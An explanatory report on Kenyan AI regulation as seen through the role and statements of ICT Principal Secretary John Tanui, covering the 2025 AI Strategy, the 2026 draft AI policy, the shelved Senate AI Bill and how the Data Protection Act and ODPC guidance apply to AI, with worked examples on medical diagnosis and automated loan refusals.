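# John Tanui on AI regulation and governance in Kenya

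## Tanui's office and the rules Kenya already applies to AI

John Kipchumba Tanui is a Kenyan engineer and senior civil servant who has been Principal Secretary (PS) for ICT and the Digital Economy since December 2022. A PS runs a division of a ministry, called a State department, under a Cabinet Secretary, Kenya's equivalent of a minister. Tanui's department is part of the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy. The ministry wrote the Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030 (the AI Strategy) and the draft AI policy that it opened for comment in July 2026. Kenya has no law devoted to AI, so companies and public bodies that use it must follow general statutes on data protection, cybercrime and consumer rights.

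### Career

Tanui holds a bachelor's degree in electrical and communication engineering from Moi University and an MBA from the University of Nairobi, according to Business Daily's *Matiang'i picks ex-Huawei boss to head Konza city*. He began his career at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and rose to deputy country chief executive, responsible for Kenya, Tanzania, Somalia and Djibouti. His official biography from Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy lists more than 15 years at Huawei and more than 7 at his next employer, but only "over 17 years" in the industry in total. These figures don't fit together well, so they are best treated as rough.

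Tanui next worked for the Konza Technopolis Development Authority, the state corporation building a technology city at Konza as part of Vision 2030, Kenya's long-term development plan. Fred Matiang'i, then the Cabinet Secretary for ICT, chose him from three candidates put forward by the authority's board, The Standard reported. Tanui became its first chief executive after Catherine Adeya had run it for two years in an acting capacity. He made the move in about 2015, counting back seven years from late 2022. His experience before government was therefore mostly in building and running things, and neither job was as a regulator.

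President William Ruto then nominated him as one of 51 Principal Secretaries. The National Assembly approved all of them on 1 December 2022, and Ruto published the appointments in the official gazette the same day (Capital FM, *President Ruto gazettes 51 Principal Secretary nominees*, 2022). They were sworn in on 2 December. Ruto's predecessor, Uhuru Kenyatta, had 26 Principal Secretaries (The Star, 2022), so each of Ruto's got a narrower brief, and broadcasting and telecommunications went to a different PS from ICT.

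Because of this split, a remark on AI from "a PS in the ICT ministry" is not necessarily Tanui's. Stephen Isaboke, the current PS for broadcasting and telecommunications, also talks about AI. Njaaga reports in *Data theft equals property theft, PS Isaboke warns marketers* that Isaboke urged marketers to use it responsibly.

In a press release of 13 October 2026, Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy still named Tanui as Principal Secretary and reported his call for closer ties between industry and colleges.

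### What a Principal Secretary can and cannot do

Article 155 of the Constitution establishes the office of PS (Sheriaplex, *Article 155 of The Constitution of Kenya*). The President nominates a PS from people the Public Service Commission recommends, and appoints the nominee once the National Assembly approves. The President may later move a PS to another department. For example, Ruto moved PS John Ololtuaa from tourism to basic education in June 2026 (Kibugi, 2026, *PS Tanui, Ololtuaa discuss digital learning in schools*).

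Kenya Law's *National Government Co-ordination Act* divides responsibilities between the Cabinet Secretary and the PS. Section 9 makes the Cabinet Secretary responsible for "policy formulation and guidance" and the link between the State department and the President or Parliament. Section 12 makes each PS responsible for administering a State department. According to a Public Service Commission advertisement reproduced in Great Kenyan Jobs' *Principal Secretary job at Public Service Commission Kenya (PSCK)*, a PS answers to the Cabinet Secretary, carries out government policies and the department's strategic plan, and serves as the department's accounting officer, the official who has to account for its money.

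Tanui's department can draft a policy and run the public consultation on it, and Tanui can advise the Cabinet Secretary on what to adopt. He cannot adopt a policy without the Cabinet Secretary's approval or pass a law. The Cabinet Secretary is William Kabogo, a former member of Parliament. State House Kenya's *Kabogo, Kinyanjui, and Kagwe Take Oath of Office* describes his swearing-in, which Ruto's *Remarks by His Excellency William Samoei Ruto* (2025) dates to 17 January 2025. Kabogo urged Kenyans to take part when the ministry asked for public views on the draft AI policy, according to allAfrica's *Govt Opens Public Participation On Kenya's AI Policy* (2026).

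Much of the job is coordination. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya advances digital transformation* describes a week of meetings Tanui held with the Open University of Kenya, a new science and technology institute at Konza, and the Konza authority itself. The meeting with the authority dealt with widening its mandate, including in AI, after the President had signed a new Technopolis Act. Even without making rules, a PS can have a good deal of influence by deciding which projects go ahead and which partners are heard.

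Tanui's public remarks are fairly good evidence of the government's line but rather weak evidence of his own views. He answers to a Cabinet Secretary, Cabinet decisions bind every Cabinet Secretary under section 10 of the Co-ordination Act, and the President can move him. When he opened an ICT leadership workshop in Naivasha, the official report, Kilonzo's *State unveils sweeping reforms to embed digital systems in public service*, presented his speech as the State's own announcement. If he disagreed with a policy, he would most likely do so in private, leaving no record.

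### Strategy, policy, petition, bill, act

News reports on Kenyan AI regulation mix up five kinds of document, and only one of them is law.

A strategy, such as the AI Strategy, sets out what the government wants to achieve over some years and the steps it means to take, and ignoring it is not against the law. A policy states the government's settled position on a subject and often prepares the ground for legislation. A policy is usually expected to come first and a strategy to carry it out, but Kenya's AI strategy came first and included a recommendation to write a policy. Neither document creates duties for companies or citizens. Carrying out government policy is part of a PS's job, but that is a matter of civil service discipline. The 2026 AI policy is also still a draft.

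The draft Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023 reached the National Assembly attached to a petition, so despite its title it was not yet a bill before the House. Article 119 of the *Constitution*, in the University of Bern's online text, gives every person the right to petition Parliament, or ask it to consider any matter within its authority, including making or repealing a law. Parliament has to deal with the request but need not grant it.

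A bill is a proposed law that a member or a committee of Parliament has introduced. Cabinet Secretaries and Principal Secretaries are not members, so a parliamentarian must introduce even a bill that the ministry writes. The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 came from a senator, Karen Nyamu, rather than from the ministry. Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) dates its publication to 19 February 2026 and its first reading, the formal introduction, to 2 April. After the first reading, a committee studies the bill and reports back, and then the whole House debates it and votes. A bill that starts in the Senate must also pass the National Assembly.

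A bill becomes an act once Parliament has passed it and the President has signed it. The President has 14 days to sign the bill or send it back with objections, which Parliament can override by a two-thirds vote. The act appears in the gazette within seven days of signature and normally takes effect 14 days after publication. It then binds everyone it covers, including the government.

Acts often let the executive fill in details through regulations, which are also binding. This is the closest a ministry comes to making law, and Parliament can annul the result. In September 2026 the Senate annulled three sets of transport rules because the road safety authority had not consulted the public properly, according to allAfrica's *Senate Throws Out NTSA Regulations for Lack of Public Participation* (2026). If the ministry ever issues AI regulations under a future act, a poor public consultation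 by a department like Tanui's could lead Parliament to annul them.

### Three ways to regulate AI

Discussions of what Kenya should do next use three terms, which people sometimes treat as rival options.

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known example. It bans a few practices, places heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and places few requirements on most everyday software.

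Under sector-specific regulation, the bodies that already oversee banking, health or telecommunications make and enforce the rules for AI in their own fields. In the United Kingdom, existing regulators apply five common principles without a new AI statute. *AI Watch*, the law firm White & Case's survey of AI rules around the world, notes that this lets businesses deal with regulators they already know, but two regulators may read the same principle differently. In Kenya, the Central Bank would, for instance, set the terms on which lenders may use AI to score borrowers.

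A standalone AI law is a single statute devoted to AI, usually with its own regulator. Nyamu's bill proposes such a law and would create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner.

These can be combined because they settle different things: how strict the rules are, who enforces them, and what legal form they take. White & Case describes Kazakhstan's AI law as both standalone and risk-based. The EU's act is too, and it leaves much of the enforcement to authorities that member states choose. By default, existing financial supervisors enforce its rules on high-risk AI in banks. Kenya could likewise pass one act that sorts uses of AI by risk and leaves lending to the Central Bank and diagnosis to the health regulators.

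An official who calls for risk-based rules, or who wants sector regulators involved, has therefore not taken a side on whether Kenya needs an AI act. This is easy to miss in short remarks at public events, where officials rarely say what legal form the rules should take.

### The laws that apply now

As of early December 2026, Kenya has no dedicated AI law in force, and one does not look close. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the Senate's ICT committee turned against the AI Bill in October. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that a committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill. The decision belongs to the full Senate.

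Three general statutes do most of the work in the meantime. White & Case lists them, and so does another law firm in CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*:

- The Data Protection Act, 2019 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them significantly.
- The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act, 2018 protects critical information infrastructure and puts duties on whoever owns or operates it, so those duties reach an AI system only when the system counts as such infrastructure.
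- The Consumer Protection Act, 2012 covers people who buy or use AI products, as it covers buyers of other goods and services.

Besides its infrastructure rules, the cybercrime statute contains offences such as unauthorised access to a computer system and the publication of false information, which apply whether or not the offender used AI. In July, *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) described the government's approach as a dedicated bill together with tighter cybercrime law. In December, a government technical committee proposed a national framework against AI-enabled cyber threats, including deepfakes, according to *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes* (Whitehead, 2026). The framework is still only a proposal. The Kenya Bureau of Standards published a draft code of practice for AI in April 2024 and took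 comments until June of that year, but has not finalised it.

CMS's conclusion that there is currently no regulatory oversight of AI in Kenya is true only in the sense that no regulator is dedicated to AI. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner enforces the Data Protection Act, which covers a lender that rejects applicants by algorithm. The weakness is that none of the three statutes was written with AI in mind. It is hard to see which of them would apply to a firm that builds a powerful model but handles no personal data, sells nothing to consumers and runs no critical infrastructure.

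Bulelani Jili, a researcher who has written on Kenyan technology governance, thinks this may not require a new statute. Jili's *Kenya Must Update its Regulatory Frameworks to Keep Pace with AI* argues that existing rules fall short, but that the authorities could fix much of this by working out in detail how current laws apply to AI. The work would be slow, and departments like Tanui's would do a good part of it.

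### Dated occasions

Few of Tanui's dated public engagements were mainly about AI rules. The clearest example is the launch of the AI Strategy, and the others here concern digital policy more broadly.

- 4 March 2025: Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, where he spoke about Kenya's digital master plan, as The Standard's *Kenya's Vision 2030 spotlighted at Huawei's global ICT sustainability roundtable* (2025) reported.
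- 27 March 2025: the ministry's launch of the AI Strategy.
- June 2026: talks on digital transformation with a delegation from the European Union, Germany, Estonia and France, which TechAfrica News (2026) reported on 18 June.

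## The ministry's 2025 strategy and 2026 draft policy

Most of Tanui's public remarks on AI come from four events between March 2024 and July 2026. He mentioned benefits at all four, but discussed misuse only in Barcelona in March 2025, and only in general terms.

### Tanui's statements, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 Tanui spoke on behalf of Eliud Owalo, then the Cabinet Secretary, at the opening of a ministerial conference in Seoul on AI, digital technologies and democracy. According to Ranjan (2024), in *Kenya Champions Ethical AI Use at International Conference in Seoul*, he reaffirmed Kenya's commitment to ethical use of AI and said that AI should improve human life while respecting fundamental freedoms and democratic values. This benefit is very broad, and Ranjan mentions no specific harm. Ranjan paraphrases the speech without quoting it, so it's hard to tell how strongly Tanui put any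 of this.

At Mobile World Congress in Barcelona on 3 March 2025, Tanui said the "absence of clear guidelines has hindered our ability to govern AI effectively" and created a risk of misuse, The Standard (2025) reported. He called for global security measures to keep AI in safe hands and mentioned international talks about tools that could detect unethical uses. He also listed cybersecurity and data protection as challenges. He did not name a particular kind of misuse, such as fraud or surveillance.

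He was more concrete about the benefits. He said health, mining, manufacturing and exploration already used AI, and that it could be a "game-changer" for the digital economy if people used it properly. He also pointed to the more than 20,000 government services Kenya had put online, which over 13 million citizens used. The Standard's article calls the document he was promoting a draft policy in some places and a draft strategy in others. It must have been the AI Strategy, which the ministry launched about three weeks later, because work on the policy only began that November.

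At the AI Strategy's launch on 27 March 2025, Tanui talked about new innovation hubs and the government's approval of a national cloud policy, which he said would widen access to digital tools including AI. He called the strategy "the next great thing for our country" (Kenya News Agency, *CS Kabogo Unveils AI Strategy 2025-2030 to Lead Kenya’s Digital Revolution*). According to the ministry's own account, he also mentioned a training centre for digital and AI skills, set up with the United Nations Development Programme (Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, *Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched*). His reported remarks didn't mention any harms from AI, though Kabogo talked about ethics and malicious use at the same event.

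On 21 July 2026 Tanui spoke in Nairobi at the opening of the consultation on the draft AI policy. He said AI would shape economic growth, public services and global competitiveness. The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya opens draft AI policy for public consultation* (2026) quotes him as saying the question was not whether Kenya should embrace AI but "how we govern it responsibly while unlocking its full potential". In a longer version of the remarks published by Khusoko (2026), a Kenyan news site, he said the quality of the public's comments would decide how well Kenya could foster innovation, protect rights and build digital trust. He mentioned protecting rights but did not name any harm that AI might cause.

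### How much of the wording is his own

Tanui's Barcelona remark closely follows the *Kenya National AI Strategy Draft for Public Validation* (2025), which his ministry released in January 2025. According to Business Daily's *Kenya moves to regulate artificial intelligence amid rising use*, the ministry warned in the draft that without clear guidelines and frameworks, AI development might outpace the country's ability to govern it effectively, leading to potential misuse and harm. Tanui's sentence has "clear guidelines", "ability to govern", "effectively" and "potential misuse" in the same order, so he was almost certainly repeating the draft.

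Tanui's one change was to say that the lack of guidelines had already held the government back, when the ministry had warned only that it might. His claim is stronger, but he gave no example of a case the government had been unable to deal with, so it may just be loose phrasing. The ministry's draft was more specific about harms. It covered misuse of data, unauthorised access, people losing control of their personal information, and extractive practices by big technology companies.

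Tanui's July 2026 line also has a precedent. Kabogo told the launch audience in March 2025 that "the question isn't whether we shall adopt AI but how we will shape it" (Kimani, 2025, *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*). Tanui used the same construction, with "govern" in place of "shape". In July 2026, Kabogo still described a choice between simply adopting innovation and shaping its future (allAfrica).

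The change of verb is thin evidence that Tanui cares more about regulation than Kabogo does, since it is only one word and a speechwriter may have picked it. Tanui heads the department responsible for AI policy, so some of the ministry's phrases may have started with him. His statements closely match the ministry's position, and none of them departs from it.

### Governance and risk in the AI Strategy

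The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) is mainly a plan for building an AI industry. Its three pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Governance is one of four supporting "enablers", alongside talent, investment, and a combined category for ethics, equity and inclusion. Kimani reported that the ministry put the cost at 152 billion Kenyan shillings or more by 2030, with half going to infrastructure.

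In the strategy, the ministry defines AI governance as the policies, guidelines and practices that keep AI responsible, ethical and transparent, including oversight, risk management and accountability. It lists automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and unauthorised surveillance as misuses of AI. These are more specific than anything in Tanui's reported remarks. In response, the ministry proposes an "agile and dynamic" governance framework that would protect privacy and hold those who deploy AI accountable to the public.

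According to the accounting firm EY (2025), the government would review existing laws on employment, intellectual property and cybercrime, and introduce a "soft" framework, which normally means guidance and voluntary codes rather than penalties. It would pass AI legislation later, "as AI adoption matures". This order matters for the later arguments over timing. On the day of the launch, Kabogo promised an AI bill within four months, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to legislate later.

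Tanui signed the strategy's acknowledgments. In them he thanks the working group and the foreign partners, including German, EU, Canadian and British bodies, but doesn't say what the rules should be. The acknowledgments also credit the Cabinet Secretary for "her support", although Kabogo, who signed the foreword, is a man. The wording probably dates from before Kabogo took office in January 2025. Tanui may not have written the acknowledgments himself, even though he signed them.

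### The Bureau of Standards' code of practice

When the strategy came out, the Kenya Bureau of Standards had already drafted a voluntary code, an obvious tool for soft regulation. *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Code of Practice for AI Applications* (2024) contains recommendations for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. It draws on international standards, the US government's AI risk framework and the EU's AI Act.

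Much of the code covers how to show that a system deserves trust. Developers should test it in many settings before release, have testers attack it to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and record where it fails. They should also plan for recovery after a fault and make sure a person can intervene while the system is running. These steps are more practical than the AI Strategy's general principles, and a small firm could start using them without waiting for Parliament.

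The drafting committee included a university, the airports authority and a sugar company, but Tanui's ministry is not on the list of members. In *Validation of DKS 3007 Code of Practice for Artificial Intelligence*, Musumba describes the Bureau's technical committee working on the code. CMS notes that the code remains unfinished. In June 2026 an industry group was still calling it "KS/DKS 3007", which combines the prefixes for an adopted Kenya Standard (KS) and a draft one (DKS). Tanui does not appear to have commented publicly on the code.

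### The draft AI policy

The ministry started work on the policy in November 2025 and planned to finish by June 2026, according to Chepkorir (2026), in *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy*. A working group from government, universities, startups and civil society led the drafting. The Kenya ICT Action Network (a policy forum), the British High Commission, the EU, Germany and Canada supported the process, according to Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya AI Policy Draft Released for Public Consultation*.

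The public then had two weeks to comment. The Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy's *Call for Comments* (2026) asked people to quote the provision they objected to and supply exact replacement wording, a format that suits law firms and advocacy groups much better than ordinary citizens.

The draft covers AI and other fast-moving technologies, such as blockchain and quantum computing. It would set up several new bodies, including a steering committee at the top and a National AI and Other Emerging Technologies Council below it. Ngugi calls the council the central regulator, while Ogada (2026), in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data*, says it would coordinate ministries, regulators, academia and companies. These roles are quite different, since a coordinator cannot fine anyone. The council's powers would depend on a later law.

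A Kenya AI Safety Institute would assess high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before they are widely deployed. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback* adds that the institute would run red-teaming and track incidents, and that high-risk systems would also need impact assessments and independent audits.

Under the draft policy, people would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and could question an important automated decision or ask for a review. A bank that turned down a customer, for example, would have to explain why, even if it had published a description of how its lending algorithm works. A human would also have to oversee high-risk decisions about legal rights, health or public benefits.

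Issaias and Khaoma (2026), lawyers at the firm Bowmans Kenya, describe the draft as a roadmap for reforming existing laws. Future legislation would divide liability among those who develop, sell, operate and use an AI system. The main new statute would be an AI and Other Emerging Technologies Governance Act, which would establish the council and define its powers.

The draft therefore combines all three approaches to regulation:

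- Its risk-based parts are the tiers, the assessments and audits for high-risk systems, and the lighter duties for everything else.
- Its sector-specific parts are the standards that technical groups would write for each field, and the role left to existing regulators within their own mandates.
- The planned Governance Act, with its council, is a standalone AI law.

Tanui has backed the draft as a whole. Ogada reports that he said it addresses gaps in governance, infrastructure and coordination, but that doesn't show whether he would put the new act ahead of other measures, such as stronger powers for the health regulators.

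### A diagnostic tool under the draft

Faster diagnosis of tuberculosis is one of the health benefits the ministry hopes for. Suppose a foreign company sells Kenyan hospitals software that looks for signs of the disease in chest X-rays. If the government adopted the draft and passed the laws to support it, the process would probably go like this:

1. The company falls under the rules even if it has no office in Kenya, because hospitals there use its software. Research in a controlled setting that never reaches the public would be exempt.
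2. The software counts as high-risk, since it affects decisions about health. The company needs an impact assessment and an independent audit.
3. The Safety Institute tests it for bias and security. One sensible check would be whether it misses more cases among Kenyan patients than among the patients whose scans trained it.
4. The company and the hospitals follow the Data Protection Act when they handle scans, and may have to store sensitive data in Kenya.
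5. They also meet whatever standards the technical group for health has written.
6. A public hospital's system goes into a public registry. Patients learn that AI is involved, a clinician oversees the result, and a patient can ask for an explanation or a review.
7. If the software fails, someone has to report the incident, and the law sets out how the developer, the vendor and the hospital share liability.

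Ogada describes an assessment by the institute rather than an approval, so it is unclear whether a bad result at the third step would keep the software out of hospitals.

Timing is another weak point. New systems would have to comply only once the supporting regulations came into force. Khusoko reports that systems already in use would get two years to complete a risk assessment, and high-risk systems would get three. The extra year presumably allows for a harder assessment, but the systems most able to hurt people could then run the longest without one. If a hospital bought the X-ray software today, the Data Protection Act would be the only item on the list already in force.

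### Objections to the draft

The Association for Competitive Technology, which represents small app developers, complained to Tanui in a letter of 5 June 2026 that Kenya was copying foreign rules (*Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology*, 2026). It argued that several prescriptive regimes abroad had not been shown to help small firms compete, and that Kenya could take on the costs of those regimes without getting the benefits.

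The letter was about a separate data governance policy, but the draft AI policy is open to the same criticism because its risk tiers resemble the EU's. However, ACT asked for rules that scale with risk and objects to heavy audits of every model or dataset. The draft AI policy reserves the heaviest duties for high-risk systems. The UK, which has no general AI statute, also supported the drafting, so foreign support doesn't necessarily lead to a copy of the EU's law.

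Others think Kenya is regulating too early. Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* argues that risk-based rules have limits while an industry is still young. That argument was about Senator Nyamu's AI Bill, which a Senate committee later objected to on similar grounds. It would also apply to a Governance Act with real penalties. The ministry's best answer is the draft's grace periods and its exemptions for personal use and controlled research. Tanui says the question is how to govern AI, not whether to embrace it, but that doesn't really answer the objection, because someone can accept that AI needs governing and still think a new act should wait.

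The objection about overlapping bodies seems the strongest. In *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*, Kambua (2026) sets out the comments of CIPESA, a regional internet policy group. Section 3.5.1 of the draft commits the government to a Governance Act without acknowledging that a similar bill was already before the Senate. The proposed councils may overlap too. According to ACT, the data governance policy would create a National Data Governance and Emerging Technologies Council, alongside the data protection and communications regulators. The draft AI policy has its own council for AI and other emerging technologies. The ministry may intend to merge the two councils, but as the documents stand, a startup could reasonably be unsure which one it answers to.

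CIPESA also wants a more powerful regulator, which is roughly the opposite of ACT's concern. It asked for a council with explicit authority to audit, demand information, enforce the rules and report directly to Parliament. It doubts the council would be independent enough, and points out that many Kenyan institutions are short of money and staff. The ministry could not solve these shortages by fixing the wording, because a Safety Institute without qualified testers cannot assess much.

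The Eastleigh Voice reported that the government promised to work the public's comments into the final policy. Tanui does not appear to have publicly answered any of these objections individually.

### After 4 August 2026

Ngugi expected the draft to go to Cabinet and then into the official gazette once the ministry had dealt with the comments. The policy's latest entry in Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules around the world, is dated the day comments closed and gives its status as "processing consultation".

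On 10 September, Kimaiyo (2026) reported in *Kenya moves towards AI policy* on remarks by Emmanuel Kata, secretary of the government's ICT Security Directorate, at a meeting on AI safety at Daystar University. Kata said the policy was at the "draft validation stage" and that public participation would begin once the Principal Secretary and the Cabinet Secretary had approved the draft. His account was confusing because the public had already had a chance to comment in July and August.

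Kata may have meant a second round on a revised draft, or may have been working from an old timetable. Kimaiyo could also have misunderstood. A second round would need two approvals, one of them Tanui's, which would give him more control over the policy than his public remarks suggest.

No final version had appeared by early December, about five months after the original target. The Senate committee that recommended dropping the AI Bill said AI legislation should wait for a national policy, Whitehead reported on 4 December. If the full Senate agrees, the next attempt at an AI law will have to wait until Tanui's department finishes the policy.

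## The Data Protection Act in Tanui's account of AI governance

Tanui linked data protection to AI at several events in 2026. He presents the Data Protection Act as part of what makes Kenya attractive to digital businesses, and his department is preparing a broader data policy to go with it. He does not appear to have publicly explained how the Act applies to an AI system.

### Tanui's statements in 2026

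On 26 January 2026, Tanui opened the Data Privacy Conference in Mombasa, organised by the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC). He posted on X that trust was "the currency of the digital economy", according to People Daily's *ICT PS Tanui calls for strong data governance to support digital economy* (2026). He urged people to stop treating privacy rules as a matter of compliance and to see them as "strategic enablers of innovation and economic growth". AI came up only in a list of things that depend on data, alongside finance and e-commerce.

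Tanui partly credited the Act with making Kenya a regional digital hub, and said the gains would last only if governance was predictable, interoperable and people-centred. ODPC (2026) quotes him asking participants for solutions that "balance innovation with accountability". Taken literally, his post is wrong about the law, since the Act consists largely of compliance obligations and some breaches can lead to prison. He presumably meant that firms should see these obligations as more than a burden.

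On 29 May he spoke in Nairobi to data centre operators and cloud providers. Owiti (2026), in *Kenya targets digital economy growth by 2035*, reports him saying the government was in the final stages of developing its data policies. He named three pillars of AI policy: infrastructure, data, and a third that combined research, skills and innovation. He said Kenya needed a data governance framework so that AI "can take advantage of standardised data". His reported remarks were about investment and the supply of usable data, and didn't mention privacy or the Act, although the ODPC had sent representatives. The draft he described as in its "final stages" was still open for comment, as the ministry had begun consulting on it three days earlier and closed the consultation on 5 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation*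 (2026).

### A base for further rules

Tanui is not known to have said whether the Act is enough for AI. The best evidence is *Government Moves to Strengthen Kenya's Data Governance Framework* (Tamim and Mukasia, 2026), a report for the ministry on a data policy workshop held on 5 February 2026. At the workshop, Tanui complained of "fragmented legal frameworks" and said the new policy would align with the Act. According to the report, the policy would add risk-based audits and stronger oversight of automated decisions.

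Tanui seems to treat the Act as a base for further rules. It already covers automated decisions, so he would have little reason to promote more oversight of them if he thought the Act was sufficient. However, his complaint was about data in general, and the line about automated decisions is the ministry's summary rather than a quotation. This evidence also doesn't show that he wants a standalone AI law.

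The draft National Data Governance Policy is mostly about making data available. Gichana (2026), in *A Deep-Dive of the Draft Data Governance Policy, 2026*, explains that it would cover non-personal data, which the Act does not, and require "Data Governance Impact Assessments" for high-risk processing. A National Chief Data Officer would run a new Data Governance Office. Njoya (2026), in *Kenya Seeks to Monetize Public Data While Preserving Privacy Protections*, reports that the government would also open a marketplace with at least 1,000 public datasets over five years, excluding directly identifiable personal information. The ministry had hoped to start implementing the policy in July 2026.

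### The parts of the Act that reach AI

The *Data Protection Act* (2019), as published by Kenya Law, covers any processing of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. It therefore applies to AI systems that process such data, although it never mentions artificial intelligence. Its duties fall on data controllers, who decide why and how to process the data, and on data processors, who process it for them. A foreign company has these duties too if it processes data about people in Kenya.

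Three parts matter most for AI:

- **Principles (section 25).** Controllers and processors must handle data lawfully, fairly and transparently, collect only what they need, keep it accurate, and not reuse it for an incompatible purpose. The last rule matters a lot for training, because developers often want data that someone collected for another reason.
- **Impact assessments (section 31).** Before any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights, the organisation must assess whether the processing is necessary, what could go wrong and how to prevent it. It must submit the report 60 days before processing starts.
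- **Automated decisions (section 35).** The right not to face a solely automated decision with legal or significant effects has exceptions. It does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or where the person has consented.

The exceptions look wide, since lending, insurance and employment all involve contracts. But section 35(3) requires the organisation to notify the person in writing of any such decision, and lets the person ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision that is not solely automated. Nothing in that subsection limits it to decisions outside the exceptions, so the better reading is that an exception permits the automated decision but preserves the right to notice and review.

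Regulation 22 of Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, guard against errors, eliminate discriminatory effects, and make sure people can get a human to intervene.

### The ODPC's guidance on AI

The ODPC's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) explains how the regulator thinks the Act applies to AI. It distinguishes developers, who build, train or substantially modify a system, from deployers, who use one in their operations. A bank that builds and uses its own model is both a developer and a deployer.

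Developers need a lawful basis for training on personal data, even if the data is public. A public hospital, for instance, could not simply hand patient records to a company building a commercial diagnostic tool. Developers should also test for bias, secure the training data, and delete or anonymise it when they no longer need it.

Deployers must tell people that they use AI, provide human review of significant automated decisions, and keep checking the system for errors and bias after launch. The ODPC also treats a score or prediction about an identifiable person as personal data, so people can ask to see it. The ODPC lists credit scoring, health diagnostics and recruitment as high-risk uses, which need an impact assessment and regular audits.

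The note is not law. Section 74 of the Act lets the Data Commissioner issue guidelines, but an enforcement notice must name the provision of the Act at issue, so ignoring the note would not be sufficient grounds for one. Firms still have good reason to follow the note, because the ODPC handles complaints and will probably apply its own reading of the Act until the High Court rejects it.

The ODPC's note goes further than the Act in places. Its table of high-risk uses lists a data protection officer as "mandatory" for health AI, while section 24 of the Act says only that an organisation "may" appoint one. ACT, the small developers' association, had told Tanui in June that guidance should not expand the duties in primary legislation, which is a sound objection on this point.

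### When a model refuses a loan

Suppose a market trader applies for a small loan through a phone app, and the lender's model refuses her within seconds.

Before she applied, the lender had to identify a lawful basis for using her data, complete an impact assessment and disclose the scoring in its privacy notice. It could reasonably use her mobile money history. The ODPC treats collecting contact lists and social media activity for credit scoring as a breach in one of its examples, but doesn't object to a lender using "social metadata" in a later case study, so the limit isn't clear.

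After the refusal, the lender must tell her in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that the decision was solely automated. She can then:

1. Ask for a new decision that is not solely automated. This is safer than asking the lender to "reconsider", because section 35 doesn't say that a person must do the reconsidering.
2. Ask which main factors counted against her.
3. Ask for the data and the score the lender holds on her, and have mistakes corrected, such as a repaid loan that its records show as a default.

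The lender must, within a reasonable time, comply with her request for a new decision and report the outcome in writing. She has no right to the loan, and a human may also refuse it. If the lender ignores her, she can complain to the ODPC, which has 90 days to complete its investigation. She can also claim compensation for any damage the breach caused, including distress.

The lender might argue that an automated decision was necessary for the contract because it could not afford to have staff assess thousands of small loans. That is debatable, since a person could assess the same application, only more slowly. Consent is a weaker argument because the ODPC considers it unsuitable when people must give it to get a service. If the above reading of section 35(3) is right, she keeps her right to notice and review in either case.

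If a loan officer studies an applicant's file and has the authority to overrule the model, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the applicant loses the rights in section 35. She can still see and correct her data.

The law is harder to apply when an employee clicks "confirm" on every refusal without looking. Regulation 22 defines an automated decision as one made "without any human involvement", so a lender could argue that the click exempts the decision. The ODPC's definition adds "meaningful" before "human involvement", so the trader would keep their rights under it. The ODPC's version fits the Act better, since a decision that copies the model's output still rests solely on automated processing. But a court might give more weight to the wording of the regulations than to a guidance note.

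The ministry could fix this without a new AI law. Section 35(5) lets the Cabinet Secretary make further regulations to protect people from automated decisions, and Tanui's department could draft one that adds the word "meaningful". Tanui does not appear to have proposed this.

### What the Act leaves open

The biggest gap is harm that doesn't involve personal data. In its table of when an impact assessment is necessary, the ODPC answers "No" for AI that predicts when industrial machines need maintenance. If such a system missed a boiler fault and the boiler injured a worker, the developer might have complied fully with the Act, which would not have required anyone to test the system for safety.

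General-purpose models are a less obvious case. Their training text usually contains personal data, so the Act can apply to the developer. But a developer could handle that data perfectly and still release a model that helps criminals write malicious software.

The Act also leaves a gap around government use of AI. Section 51 exempts processing that is necessary for "national security or public interest", but the Act defines neither term precisely enough to show the exemption's limits. Basic principles such as data minimisation and security still apply, but the right to contest an automated decision does not. In its guidance, the ODPC asks for specific statutory authority and independent oversight when police use AI, but this helps only if the agencies accept its interpretation.

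Re-identification is a further problem, which the planned data marketplace would make more pressing. HapaKenya's *Kenya’s draft national data governance policy needs retooling to make it useful* (2026) warns that someone could identify individuals by combining anonymised datasets, such as transit patterns and hospital admission times. It criticises the draft policy for not explicitly making deliberate re-identification a crime or penalising it heavily. The Act would apply again once the data pointed to a particular person, but the harm may already have happened by then.

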